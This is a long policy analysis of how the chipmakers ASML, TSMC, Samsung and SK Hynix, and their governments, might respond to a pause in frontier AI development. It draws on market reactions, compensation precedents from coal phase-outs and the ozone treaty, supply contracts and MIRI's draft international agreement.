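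By Thursday's close, Samsung's shares had recovered a third of Monday's loss and SK Hynix's about two-fifths, based on prices in 윤 (2026), *코스피, 美 금리 인상 버텼지만⋯외인 2.2조 매도 하락 마감*. The Federal Reserve had raised rates in the meantime, but investors had largely expected that. 聯合新聞網 reported in *台積電收高5元擋不住賣壓 台股收跌351點量能再縮* that TSMC gained 0.21% on Tuesday even though the Taiex fell again.

A month later, both Korean companies' shares fell much further than they had after Amodei's proposal, without any new call to slow down. On 15 October the Kospi dropped more than 7% during trading, with Samsung down about 8% and SK Hynix more than 10%. IBTimes AU's *South Korea's KOSPI Falls More Than 7 Percent* (2026) attributed the fall to American inflation and doubts about the profits from AI.

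### What investors may have been thinking

Even a perfect estimate of the abnormal return would not show how much a real slowdown would cost the chipmakers, because a share price reflects both the expected damage and the chance that it will happen. SK Hynix's abnormal return of about −5 points could mean that investors saw a new 10% chance of a slowdown that would halve the company's value, or a new 50% chance of one that would cut it by a tenth.

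Many investors doubted that developers would slow down. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, told Burgess and colleagues that he was not sure companies behind the leaders would accept their current place. 박 reported that Bank of America called the debate "noise" compared with the long-term trend in AI investment. The bank also likened the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might prefer a slower pace but nobody wants to slow down first.

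Others thought a slowdown might do little harm even if it happened. Billy Leung, a strategist at Global X, argued that it would not change spending on chips and power and would give companies more time to earn money from what they had built. Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets was more concerned about share prices, which she said assumed a "relentless pace" of model development, but she still expected demand for computing power to continue despite the extra safeguards.

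Leung's argument fits a voluntary slowdown better than a limit on making AI chips, because under such a limit SK Hynix could not sell more HBM, however much customers wanted it. The market's reaction in September is therefore a poor guide to what a pause on chips would cost.

On Monday, foreign investors sold a net 3.29 trillion won of Korean shares (about US$2.4 billion), while individual investors, most of them Korean, bought 2.97 trillion won, according to *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns* (Lee, 2026). These figures cover the whole market, not just the two chipmakers. But if ordinary Koreans keep buying when foreigners sell on news of a slowdown, more of the losses from a later pause will fall on South Korean voters.

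### The chipmakers talked about orders

In September, people in the chip industry said that demand had not changed. An unnamed source in the memory business told 박 that customers kept asking for more and showed no sign of cutting orders. *AI 투자 속도조절론 부상하는데···K반도체 "주문 둔화 없다"* (신, 2026) found the same in the wider Korean chip industry. In Taiwan, industry sources expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising, according to *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026).

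A source who spoke to 권 was more careful, and thought that talk of a slower pace was not enough to conclude that demand for HBM had changed. The source wanted to see what customers did with their production plans and data centres. This caution is sensible because customers had placed many of their orders before Amodei's proposal, and long-term supply agreements meant that a change in their plans might take time to appear.

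Anonymous sources have good reason to sound confident when their industry's shares have just fallen, but ASML and TSMC said much the same on the record a month later. On 14 October ASML said its order book for 2028 was well filled and some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030, according to onvista's *TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick* (2026).

TSMC reported the next day that AI demand was extremely strong and that it saw no sign of a slowdown, Lee and Blanchard wrote in *TSMC se montre "prudent" à l'approche de 2027*. But its chief executive, C.C. Wei, was cautious about 2027. He blamed higher component prices and an uncertain economy, which were hurting consumer electronics sales, and did not mention slower AI development as a reason.

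TSMC issued another statement on 23 November, after weeks of doubts about AI spending, and NOWnews printed it in full. The company said worldwide demand for AI was growing as users moved from chatbots to assistants and agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. It also said customers needed its most advanced processes whichever chip design they chose, and that those processes were still in short supply. TSMC did not mention safety or Amodei's proposal.

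These statements are about whether orders will fall, which matters to investors, but a government can't tell from them whether TSMC or SK Hynix would accept a slower pace. A chipmaker that expects strong demand could still oppose a treaty, and it would have more to lose from a limit on production.

### Nvidia took a side

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was much more direct. Two days before Amodei's proposal, he suggested that warnings about AI helped sell cybersecurity products. On 14 September, President Trump telephoned him while he was on stage at a conference in the United States. Trump said that China might be involved in the push to slow AI and that "we" would not let it happen, and Huang agreed. The next day, 권 reported, Huang told another audience that safety was an engineering problem and that developers did not have to choose between safety and speed.

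Nvidia has similar commercial interests to the chipmakers, since it sells the processors that contain their chips. The difference may be that Huang can speak to the American president, whose government has the most influence over Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If TSMC's chief executive had opposed Amodei in Taipei, he would have been addressing a government that cannot tell any of those developers to speed up or slow down.

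Trump's opposition also gave others, including the chip companies, less need to object. He said that limits on American AI would only benefit China. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, was sceptical of Amodei's request for more freedom under competition law so that developers could coordinate their safety plans.

### What their governments were doing

The home governments' other policies show some of their priorities. South Korea's industry minister spent the autumn pressing for faster chip research, and slower AI development would make his government's plans for new memory plants riskier.

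Taiwan's planned controls on AI servers bound for China match one part of Amodei's proposal. But they resulted from the trade agreement with the United States and earlier smuggling cases, so they don't show that Taiwan's government wants developers to slow down.

The Taiwanese state may also have had money at stake in TSMC's share price. On 19 October, TSMC's shares recovered from an early fall, and Kerry Huang, an analyst at Concord Securities, suspected that government-backed funds had been buying them. He told Focus Taiwan that buying TSMC is the most effective way to lift the whole index. If he was right, the government has one more reason to dislike news that drives chip shares down.

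Before Amodei's proposal, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, visited ASML with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and said that the European Union had to become a technology giant itself. He was calling for European investment and cooperation, not taking a position on how fast AI should advance. The Netherlands could want a stronger AI industry and still support limits on the most capable models, especially if European developers were below the threshold for those limits.

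### Why a chipmaker might avoid the argument

ASML and TSMC may have seen nothing to oppose yet. Amodei had asked developers to act first, and his first two steps did not call for The Hague to limit EUV machines or Seoul to ration HBM. Attacking the idea publicly might also have alarmed a company's shareholders, who would wonder why it was worried if orders were so strong.

The firms also have reason to be cautious because of their customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI use processors made by TSMC and memory from SK Hynix or Samsung, often bought or rented through other companies. In September the heads of all three AI companies supported a slower pace. A supplier would gain little from publicly disagreeing with them, particularly when Trump and Huang were already doing so.

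The companies may also do their persuading in private. ASML, Samsung and SK Hynix could discuss a future limit on chips in their regular meetings with their governments, as the theory of quiet politics would predict for a technical question. Statements to investors can neither confirm this nor rule it out.

A formal proposal to limit chip production would help distinguish between these explanations. If the companies stayed out of the debate only because Amodei's plan did not restrict them, they should object to a draft treaty that does. If they were relying on Washington, they should become more active once the White House starts to support a limit. Private lobbying would be harder to detect, but it might show up in the treaty drafts, for example as an exemption for memory used in existing data centres, added after a meeting with Samsung or SK Hynix.

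## What have other industries been paid to give up business?

The German energy company RWE owned coal power plants in Germany and the Netherlands when the two countries decided to stop burning coal for electricity. Germany agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion. The Netherlands gave the owners of most plants five or ten years' notice instead of money, and when RWE sued, a Dutch court rejected its claim.

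A limit on making AI chips would give the chip firms' home governments a similar choice. Coal shows how a state treats companies on its own territory. The treaties on ozone and climate change show what happens when a country asks other countries to pay.

### Germany buys certainty

Germany's coal law of August 2020 ends coal power by 2038. Much of the coal is lignite, a soft brown coal, and RWE in the west and LEAG in the east controlled 90% of lignite capacity. The law set payments of €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023).

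The government held auctions for hard coal plants, which can use imported coal, and owners competed to close for the lowest payment. From 2027 it could close the remaining plants without compensation, so owners had a reason to bid early. The government negotiated directly with the two lignite companies because an auction between them would have had little competition, and closing a lignite plant also affected its mine.

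Germany considered closing the lignite plants without compensation but thought this would interfere more with the owners' property rights. RWE argued that the constitution entitled it to compensation, and that by signing a contract the government avoided a bill that a court might have imposed anyway. The contract also barred litigation. No German court ever decided what RWE was owed, so the €2.6 billion is a negotiated settlement.

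The Commission had to approve the payments because EU law restricts state aid, public money that gives a company an advantage over its competitors. It doubted Germany's first calculation of lost profits, which assumed that the plants could have run for another 48 to 70 years. In December 2022 Germany submitted a much narrower calculation, which counted only the profits of eight RWE units until the end of 2026. It used electricity and carbon prices from the futures market, where companies agree prices for later delivery. Discounted at 7.5% a year, the lost profits were worth about €2.2 billion and the compensation, to be paid in ten instalments, about €1.7 billion.

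The energy crisis made this calculation much easier to defend. The average German electricity price rose from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022, so old plants began to look valuable. That year RWE agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra money. Germany argued that RWE would earn enough from running two older units for longer to make up for the earlier closures.

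Most of the money replaced future profits, because RWE had little unrecovered investment left. It would have written off 14 of its 16 units by their closing dates, and the other two would have had a book value of about €570 million in 2030.

In December 2023 the Commission concluded that the payment was state aid but that RWE needed it to close profitable plants, as Modern Power Systems' *EC approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* reported. LEAG waited until November 2025 and got stricter terms. It gets a fixed sum of about €1.2 billion for restoring mines and supporting workers. It can claim up to €550 million more only if it shows that its plants would have stayed profitable, according to Particle News' *EU Clears Up to €1.75 Billion in German Aid to Leag* (2025). Its plants close between 2028 and 2038, which is too far ahead to estimate their profits from futures prices.

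### Three weeks' notice or ten years'

The Dutch parliament banned coal power in December 2019. The most polluting plant, Hemweg in Amsterdam, had to stop within three weeks. The other four could burn coal for another five or ten years, depending on their efficiency.

The Dutch state paid Vattenfall, the owner of the Hemweg coal plant, €52.5 million. The European Commission's *Prohibition of coal for the production of electricity in the Netherlands* (2020) explains that the sum was based on Vattenfall's own data and covered the cash flow it expected for the years the plant could have run without major investment. That cash flow was discounted at 9.1% a year and adjusted for redundancy costs and tax. Independent accountants and tax specialists checked the assumptions for the ministry. The Dutch government regarded the extra years it gave the other plants as compensation in kind, since their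 owners could keep earning or convert to another fuel.

The Dutch government did pay coal plant operators when it temporarily limited their plants' output. In 2020 it announced that the plants could run at only 35% of capacity from 2022 to 2024. The operators demanded €1.9 billion, but the government lifted the cap in mid-2022, when gas became scarce after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Deccan Herald's *Dutch government to pay RWE $355 mn for not using coal*. It then awarded €331.8 million to RWE and €165.3 million to Uniper, both German companies. In April 2026 the European Commission decided that the payments were not state aid, MLex reported in *Dutch money for coal plant operators isn't state aid, EU Commission says* (2026).

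RWE claimed €1.4 billion and Uniper €1 billion for the 2030 ban itself, according to SOMO's *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper*. The district court in The Hague rejected both claims in November 2022. Uniper appealed and lost again in June 2025.

The appeal court, the Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025), first asked whether the ban amounted to expropriation, which normally requires compensation. It looked at the whole business, not just the power plant. Uniper had a lease of about 79 years on a well-connected site in the port of Rotterdam and had publicly announced plans to make hydrogen there, so it would keep something of value even if the plant closed.

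A ban that isn't expropriation can still be unlawful if it places an excessive burden on one owner. The court assumed the worst case for Uniper, in which the plant would have to close after only about 15 years. But by the time Uniper made its final decision to invest, in April 2009, ministers had repeatedly warned that new coal plants would have to cut their emissions drastically. A 2005 government report said that a plant built then might last until about 2050, when it could no longer emit any carbon dioxide.

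Uniper replied that the government had encouraged it to build. The court answered that ministers had always made their support conditional on climate policy, and that a professional investor who went ahead anyway had taken a normal business risk. It also gave some weight to the ten years' notice, which was as long as Dutch climate commitments allowed.

According to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the district court had expected companies to be especially alert when the public is already debating whether their activity is acceptable. That standard could matter for AI, though a public debate is weaker evidence than a minister's warning.

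The companies also tried arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign investors bring claims against states. Germany's highest civil court found in July 2023 that EU law left no valid basis for the arbitration, according to a minister's letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaten van het Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2023). GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase-out* (2022) reported that Uniper was due to drop its case anyway as a condition of its rescue by the German state.

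The length of notice explains the Dutch decisions well, but not why Germany paid, since some of LEAG's plants had 18 years' notice. Germany also had mining regions to win over, and about 7,500 jobs at RWE's power subsidiary depended on lignite. The Netherlands burned imported coal, so it had no miners to win over. The German companies' greater structural power is probably part of why they got more.

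### Ozone: money for countries, none for DuPont

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as coolants in fridges and propellants in spray cans until scientists found that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production and use by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

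The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had resisted controls since the 1970s. Around 1980 it stopped most of its research on substitutes, which would cost more and had no market while CFCs were legal. In 1986 it supported an international limit and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created demand for them. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel confirmed that the ozone layer was thinning, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

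DuPont received no compensation for giving up CFCs. It could accept this because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its sales and it expected to sell the replacements to the same customers. The limits also helped producers for a while, because the United States gave them free production quotas and prices were bound to rise as supply shrank. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover that windfall.

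Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but they expected to use far more as their people bought fridges. China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol that year. Either could have built a CFC industry large enough to undo much of the cut elsewhere, so the rich countries had to offer them something to join. In 1990 the rich countries created the Multilateral Fund, with US$160 million for the first three years and up to US$80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by the end of 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. The treaty gave countries another reason to join by restricting trade in CFCs with those outside it.

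The fund has since received more than US$4 billion. It pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of switching to another chemical. If new equipment costs a fridge factory US$1 million and saves it US$200,000 in running costs, the grant is about US$800,000. The fund won't pay to convert capacity that a company installed after July 1995, so nobody can profit by building a CFC factory and then asking for money to convert it.

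It has also paid chemical makers to stop production. In 1999 it agreed to give China US$150 million and India US$82 million to stop making CFCs. In 2013 it promised China up to US$385 million to stop making HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs but also damaged the ozone layer. China also had to retire idle capacity so that its companies could not restart it later.

### Oil: thirty years of asking

Since countries negotiated the first UN climate treaty in 1992, Saudi Arabia has brought up what it could lose from climate policy. Under Article 4.8 of that treaty, governments must consider what poorer countries that depend on fossil fuel exports need, including funding and insurance. In the talks leading to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, oil exporters asked for a fund to compensate them. The industrial countries refused and agreed only to "strive" to limit the harm.

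Saudi negotiators asked for financial help again before the Copenhagen summit of 2009. That year, the International Energy Agency estimated that under a strict climate agreement, the oil exporters' group OPEC would earn about four times as much between 2008 and 2030 as it had in the previous 23 years. Saudi Arabia was therefore asking for help because its income might grow more slowly than it had hoped.

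UN climate talks decide by consensus, so Saudi Arabia could block a text. It often held up other subjects, such as aid to help countries adapt to climate change, until negotiators dealt with its own. In this way it won a forum on the effects of climate policies in 2011, a clause in the Paris Agreement in 2015 and a permanent committee of experts in 2018, but it has not won a compensation fund.

Saudi Arabia's veto was worth less than China's refusal to sign the Montreal Protocol on ozone. China could have made the protocol fail by producing CFCs, while Saudi Arabia could hold up a climate treaty but couldn't stop Europeans from buying electric cars.

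### When do governments pay?

| What the state or treaty limited | Notice | Could the losing side block it? | Could it measure the loss? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German lignite plants | Months to 18 years | No, but it could sue | For the first few years | Up to €4.35 billion |
| Hemweg | Three weeks from the vote | No, but it could sue | Yes | €52.5 million |
| Output of Dutch coal plants | About two years | No, but it could sue | Yes | €497.1 million |
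| Dutch coal power from 2030 | Five to ten years | No, and it lost in court | Only roughly | None |
| CFCs in rich countries | About ten years, later less | No | Partly | None |
| CFCs in developing countries | Ten extra years | Yes, by staying out | Yes, as the cost of switching | More than US$4 billion |
| Oil sales | Decades | Only the treaty text | No | None |

A property claim seems to be worth most before a judge rules on it. RWE could offer Germany an end to the legal uncertainty, while the Dutch state risked a trial and won. Short notice strengthens such a claim because the owner has no time to recover its investment or find another use for the plant.

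A party that can block an agreement can be paid to join it, even with no legal claim to the money. China had no right to compensation for the CFCs it might have made, but the Montreal Protocol depended on its cooperation. For the same reason, the money went to countries whose refusal would have mattered, and DuPont received none of it.

Substitutes made DuPont willing to accept controls without payment. They also limited what the rich countries had to pay, since the cost of converting a factory is finite. Oil exporters had no comparable product to switch to, so they asked for money to replace income or build other industries, which could cost almost any amount.

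In every case that led to a payment, someone could also defensibly estimate the loss. Even Germany, which was willing to pay, ended up justifying its payment to RWE on the basis of only a few years of profits.

### How would chips be different?

Under a limit on AI chips, SK Hynix would make less HBM and TSMC would package fewer AI processors, but probably neither would have to close a plant. They could still have a claim to compensation. RWE's Dutch plant also stayed open under the 35% cap, and the state still paid for the electricity the plant could have sold. If Seoul ordered SK Hynix to halve its HBM output next year, the company could similarly ask to be paid for the HBM it could have sold, minus whatever it earned by making ordinary memory instead.

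The chip companies have far more to lose in factories they haven't built yet. Suppose a government bans an AI product that earns a company €10 million a year in profit. At Germany's discount rate of 7.5%, three years of lost profits are worth about €26 million today, and twenty years about €102 million. If the company claims its profits would have grown by 10% a year, the twenty-year figure rises to about €234 million, nine times the three-year one. The German case suggests that officials would accept an amount close to the lowest of these, but investors may have bought shares at prices that assumed the highest.

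Even the three-year figure would be harder to agree on for chips than for electricity. Germany could look up power prices on an exchange, but HBM and EUV machines have no comparable futures market. Long-term supply agreements would help, because they record what a customer has promised to buy. ASML could point to its orders for 2028, but it would have much less evidence for sales it hoped to make in 2035.

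The date of the estimate would matter too, because memory prices in 2026 were unusually high and a claim based on them could look absurd two years later. A cap on HBM might also raise prices, as the limits on CFCs were expected to do, and the memory makers could then recover part of their loss from customers.

ASML's legal claim would probably be weaker than RWE's. ASML would have to sue under the same property rules as Uniper, and a company that can still run its factories and sell most of its products would find it hard to prove expropriation under the test the Dutch court used. Export limits are also a closer precedent for ASML than coal is, and no Dutch cabinet has announced compensation for them.

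The chip companies also can't switch to a substitute, as DuPont did. The chemicals that replaced CFCs could cool a fridge just as well without destroying ozone, whereas a new processor that trained AI models just as well would defeat the purpose of the limit. The companies could sell more chips for phones and cars, but those buyers don't need enough of them, or pay enough, to replace the AI business.

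The four companies' governments have more to bargain with, because a limit on production would need Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean cooperation, much as the ozone treaty needed China's. American pressure could weaken their bargaining position. Money paid to a government would not automatically reach the company. Saudi Arabia owns nearly all of its national oil company, so the company's losses are largely the state's, but Taiwan's government owns only about 6% of TSMC.

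A company's claim would also depend on what its government had said before the company invested. Uniper lost partly because ministers had attached a clear condition to their support for coal. The Dutch and South Korean governments have publicly encouraged the latest expansion plans. To avoid a similar claim, the chip companies' governments would have to start attaching conditions before the companies commit to the next round of factories.

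## Would the chip firms resist a pause, weaken it or ask to be paid?

No government has negotiated a pause in frontier AI, so ASML, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix have never had to respond to one. Any answer is an inference from what the firms could lose, what their contracts protect and how they have behaved in other disputes.

The United States and China have come closest to official talks on a pause, but they are not discussing one, and nothing in their talks would stop a chip sale. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries would begin a dialogue by November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected it to cover ways of testing advanced models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,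 2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen, he said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement mentioned this agreement, and that President Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

### How to recognise each response

A firm resists a pause if it tries to keep its government from joining. It might urge ministers not to sign, pay for a public campaign, or warn that it will cancel a factory if they sign.

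A firm weakens a pause if it accepts that its government will join but lobbies for looser terms, such as a higher limit on training, an exemption for some products, a later start or fewer inspections. Some of these requests would be reasonable. SK Hynix, for example, might not want foreign inspectors near its production lines because it has trade secrets to protect. If it proposed another way to count its chips, it would probably be protecting those secrets, but rejecting every method would weaken the agreement.

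A firm asks to be paid if it offers to cooperate in return for money, guaranteed orders or some other benefit. This can look like resistance, because a firm may object loudly only to get a better offer. If it stops objecting once the government pays, it was probably bargaining.

### What a firm would compare

Suppose a government will join a pause unless its chip firm changes its mind. The firm can compare three values:

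*resisting = chance of stopping the pause × loss from the pause − cost of open opposition*

*weakening = chance of getting better terms × loss those terms avoid − cost of lobbying*

*accepting = payment × chance that the government keeps its promise*

A pause would reduce a chip firm's profit, but the main risk of opposing it openly is damage to the firm's relationships. Voters might blame a firm that fought a safety measure, and so might customers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders supported a slower pace in September. If Washington backed the pause, the firm would also risk losing American parts or licences. Lobbying over details is less risky because few people notice it.

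The rule is a simplification, since a firm could both lobby for better terms and ask for money. But it shows that the firm with the most to lose won't necessarily resist, because it may have little chance of winning.

### An example with TSMC

In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 68% of its US$46.7 billion revenue from high-performance computing, according to Toyo Keizai (2026). That is US$31.8 billion, or US$127 billion a year at that rate. This overstates AI sales because the category also includes processors for ordinary computers and games consoles, as TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history* (2025) explains. TSMC does not report how much of this revenue comes from chips for training frontier models, so the example has to assume a share.

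If the share is 30%, a pause that ended frontier training would put US$38 billion of TSMC's yearly sales at risk. At its gross margin of 66.4%, those sales bring in about US$25.3 billion in gross profit. The true loss would be somewhat larger, because TSMC would still bear the cost of idle equipment.

But TSMC could sell some of the freed capacity to customers who run existing models. 박 pointed out that growing use of these models requires more computing power even if new ones arrive more slowly. TSMC would lose US$12.7 billion if such orders replaced half of the lost business, and US$2.5 billion if they replaced nine-tenths.

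The other numbers are invented for illustration and cover one year:

- Open opposition has a 20% chance of stopping the pause and costs TSMC US$1.5 billion.
- Quiet lobbying has a 50% chance of avoiding a quarter of the loss and costs US$0.2 billion.
- The government offers US$1 billion if TSMC stops lobbying, and TSMC trusts the offer.

If no other orders replaced the business TSMC lost in a pause, resisting the pause would be worth US$3.6 billion to TSMC (20% of US$25.3 billion, minus US$1.5 billion), weakening it US$3.0 billion and accepting payment US$1 billion, so TSMC should resist. If other orders replaced half the lost business, weakening the pause would be worth the most, at US$1.4 billion. If they replaced nine-tenths, TSMC should accept payment. The table shows the results for other shares.

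| Share of high-performance computing tied to frontier training | No lost business replaced | Half replaced | Nine-tenths replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Lose $8.4bn: accept | Lose $4.2bn: accept | Lose $0.8bn: accept |
| 30% | Lose $25.3bn: resist | Lose $12.7bn: weaken | Lose $2.5bn: accept |
| 50% | Lose $42.2bn: resist | Lose $21.1bn: resist | Lose $4.2bn: accept |

Demand for running existing models therefore matters at least as much as the share of chips used for training. That demand could be strong at first, since customers already want more chips than the industry can make. It is harder to predict over several years, because people may lose interest in models that never improve.

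The replacement orders also depend on the design of the pause. A cap on training would let TSMC sell as many chips for other AI work as it liked. A limit on making AI chips would restrict those sales too, so the first column would be more accurate, though it still leaves out the lost sales of chips for running models.

A government could win TSMC's cooperation without covering its whole loss. In the case where TSMC loses US$25.3 billion, it would do better to accept any reliable payment above US$3.6 billion than to resist, because it would be giving up only a one-in-five chance of stopping the pause. If that chance were 60%, the payment would have to exceed US$13.7 billion. If American support for the pause cut the chance to almost nothing, the government would still have to pay about US$3 billion, because TSMC could try to weaken the pause's technical terms instead.

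The government could also pay too much. In the top right corner of the table, it offers US$1 billion to a company that would lose only US$0.8 billion. Officials might not notice, because TSMC and its customers know far more than they do about what the chips are for.

### What the contracts protect

Memory makers used to sell much of their output on short contracts at prices that changed every few months. AI customers now book years ahead. Samsung said in July that it planned to sell 60–70% of its memory capacity under long-term agreements. 박 reported that it had signed with the world's five largest data centre customers and was negotiating with five more big AI customers. 권 wrote that people in the industry believed the first five were Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. SK Hynix has agreements with about ten customers but has not named them.

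Samsung and SK Hynix have not published the terms of their agreements, but their American competitor Micron has disclosed more. Fourteen of Micron's sixteen agreements guarantee it a combined minimum revenue of about US$100 billion, and they run until 2030.

A minimum like this protects the seller when a customer changes its mind. If Microsoft chose to train fewer models, it would still have to pay. A legal cap on large training runs would probably make little difference to that obligation, since Microsoft could still take delivery of the memory and use it for something else.

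If a government bans delivery, contracts usually excuse both sides from performing. American sales law also excuses a seller that obeys a government order, including a foreign one. If the South Korean government halved HBM output, SK Hynix would probably not owe its customers damages for the chips it couldn't deliver, but they would not have to pay for those chips either. SK Hynix might also have to refund advance payments. The government would owe no compensation unless a law or a court required it to pay.

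So the contracts protect Samsung and SK Hynix best against the pauses that would hurt them least. This gives both firms a reason to prefer a cap on training to a limit on chips, and perhaps even to support the cap if they thought it would prevent a limit on chips.

ASML's position is similar. Its orders for 2028, and any it takes for later years, would be more likely to survive a shift in sentiment than a change in the law. Its customers would also be useful allies, because a chipmaker that has built a facility for a machine has its own reasons to oppose a ban on delivering it.

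A contract protects a supplier only if the customer can honour it. The consultancy Gartner expects four-fifths of the newer companies that specialise in AI data centres to fail, come close to failing or be taken over in the next few years, according to onvista. Samsung's five largest customers are much safer, but a supplier with weaker customers could lose contracted business even in a voluntary slowdown.

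### Four firms, three kinds of pause

The table gives the most likely response in each case. The last column is the least certain because it depends heavily on whether Washington supports the pause.

| | Developers slow down voluntarily | States cap training | States limit chips or machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TSMC** | Reassure investors | Seek light reporting rules | Resist if Washington is opposed, otherwise weaken |
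| **SK Hynix** | Rely on contracts | Seek a high threshold | Weaken, then ask to be paid |
| **Samsung** | Rely on contracts | Protect customer data | Weaken |
| **ASML** | Reassure investors | Do little | Ask for delay and exemptions |

If AI developers slowed down voluntarily, the chip firms would have no government decision to influence and could only watch their customers' spending plans. 권 reported that some observers suspect developers want a slower race partly to spend less on processors and data centres. If they are right, a voluntary slowdown could reduce the chip firms' sales more than one would expect from the developers' talk about safety.

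A cap on training would leave most sales legal, so the firms would have more to gain from adjusting the rules than from opposing them. The reporting requirements are the obvious rules to target. TSMC's shipment records reveal its customers' plans, so it could ask to report totals instead of individual orders. That would protect the customers but make a hidden data centre harder to find. SK Hynix has an extra reason to want a high threshold for the cap, because its sister company SK Telecom trains its own models.

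A limit on chips would divide the firms. SK Hynix depends most on HBM and has the fewest other products, so it would lose a larger share of its business than Samsung would. But if Washington supported the limit, resisting it openly could endanger the yearly American approvals for SK Hynix's factories in China. SK Hynix would do better to tell Seoul that the new plants in the southwest no longer make financial sense without help. President Lee has promised those plants to voters, so he might offer money or looser rules before Chey Tae-won threatened anything.

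Samsung could move more of its memory capacity to other products and might gain foundry customers if Taiwan's limit were stricter than South Korea's. It would probably focus its lobbying on how HBM was defined and how its quotas compared with its rivals'.

TSMC has more to lose from a pause than the other three firms. Taiwan's government has its own security reasons to object, which makes resistance easier for TSMC because ministers could do most of it. But Taiwan is also less able to defy Washington than the other firms' governments are. If the United States backed a pause, TSMC would probably seek exemptions for chips that run existing models and ask its allies among American chip designers for help.

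A limit on new machines would hurt ASML later than a limit on chips would hurt a chipmaker, because ASML could keep servicing the machines it has already sold. ASML would probably ask to deliver all orders signed before the treaty. Allowing this could undo much of the limit, even though the request sounds fair. If talks took two years, customers could order early to avoid the quota, much as Chinese chipmakers bought the machines they could still get while export controls tightened. ASML would also have little hope of a large payment, since no government has announced any compensation to it for those controls.

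### A published treaty and its openings

Proposals for an international limit on AI computing predate the calls of 2026. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a ban on AI systems above a set amount of computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has since published a much more detailed draft. MIRI considers superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, likely to cause human extinction.

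*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. By mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the higher limit. People could keep using those models but not retrain them on a large scale. Chipmaking could continue, but inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They would monitor the making of HBM and processors, then testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

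Four parts of the draft would give the chip firms and their governments something to bargain over.

Under the draft, an Executive Council could limit the world's yearly output of AI chips. The limit would allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion", but the draft gives no figure. For TSMC, the difference between 2% and 15% growth a year could be worth more than any payment. The draft also does not say how the Council would divide the total among companies. TSMC would want shares based on past sales, while Samsung's foundry would prefer almost any other method.

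Member countries could normally sell chips to one another, but the whole Council would have to approve each transfer of chipmaking equipment. The Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so China could stop ASML from sending a machine to SK Hynix in South Korea. The Dutch and South Korean governments would have strong reasons to demand automatic approval for sales between members, or a vote.

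The draft restricts research into making AI chips and designing more efficient ones. A technical body under the Council would decide which projects to forbid and which only to monitor. These restrictions could hurt the firms more than a limit on output. TSMC earned 41% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter from 2- and 3-nanometre processes, according to Toyo Keizai, and it charges high prices because its rivals can't match those processes. If TSMC had to stop improving, they would have years to catch up. ASML spent €1.3 billion on research in the second quarter, about 14% of its sales, according to its *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026), and much of that money goes into better machines for making the same chips.

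A country could withdraw from the agreement after a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. For South Korea, that would mean giving up much of its most valuable industry. Seoul would have to get what it wanted before joining, because it could not credibly threaten to leave afterwards.

Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by their draft agreement without becoming a party, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then accept inspectors without having a formal say in the rules. The draft also presumes that countries will refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties, so ASML might be unable to supply TSMC without a special exception. Negotiating that exception would be Taiwan's best chance to influence the terms, since no other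 country could quickly replace TSMC's output.

Much of the rest would be left to technical annexes, including the exact definition of an AI chip and how factories would be monitored. Few voters would follow a dispute over how much HBM a chip may carry before it counts as an AI chip, but the firms' engineers would probably be advising both sides.

The supplier countries might get to these questions too late. In one scenario in the draft, Washington and Beijing first test the arrangements between themselves, then use them as a model for other countries. The model might be hard to change by the time Seoul and The Hague joined. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes including every country with advanced chip manufacturing in the negotiations. That would help South Korea, but the Netherlands makes chipmaking machines and few advanced chips, so it would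 need a broader definition to be included.

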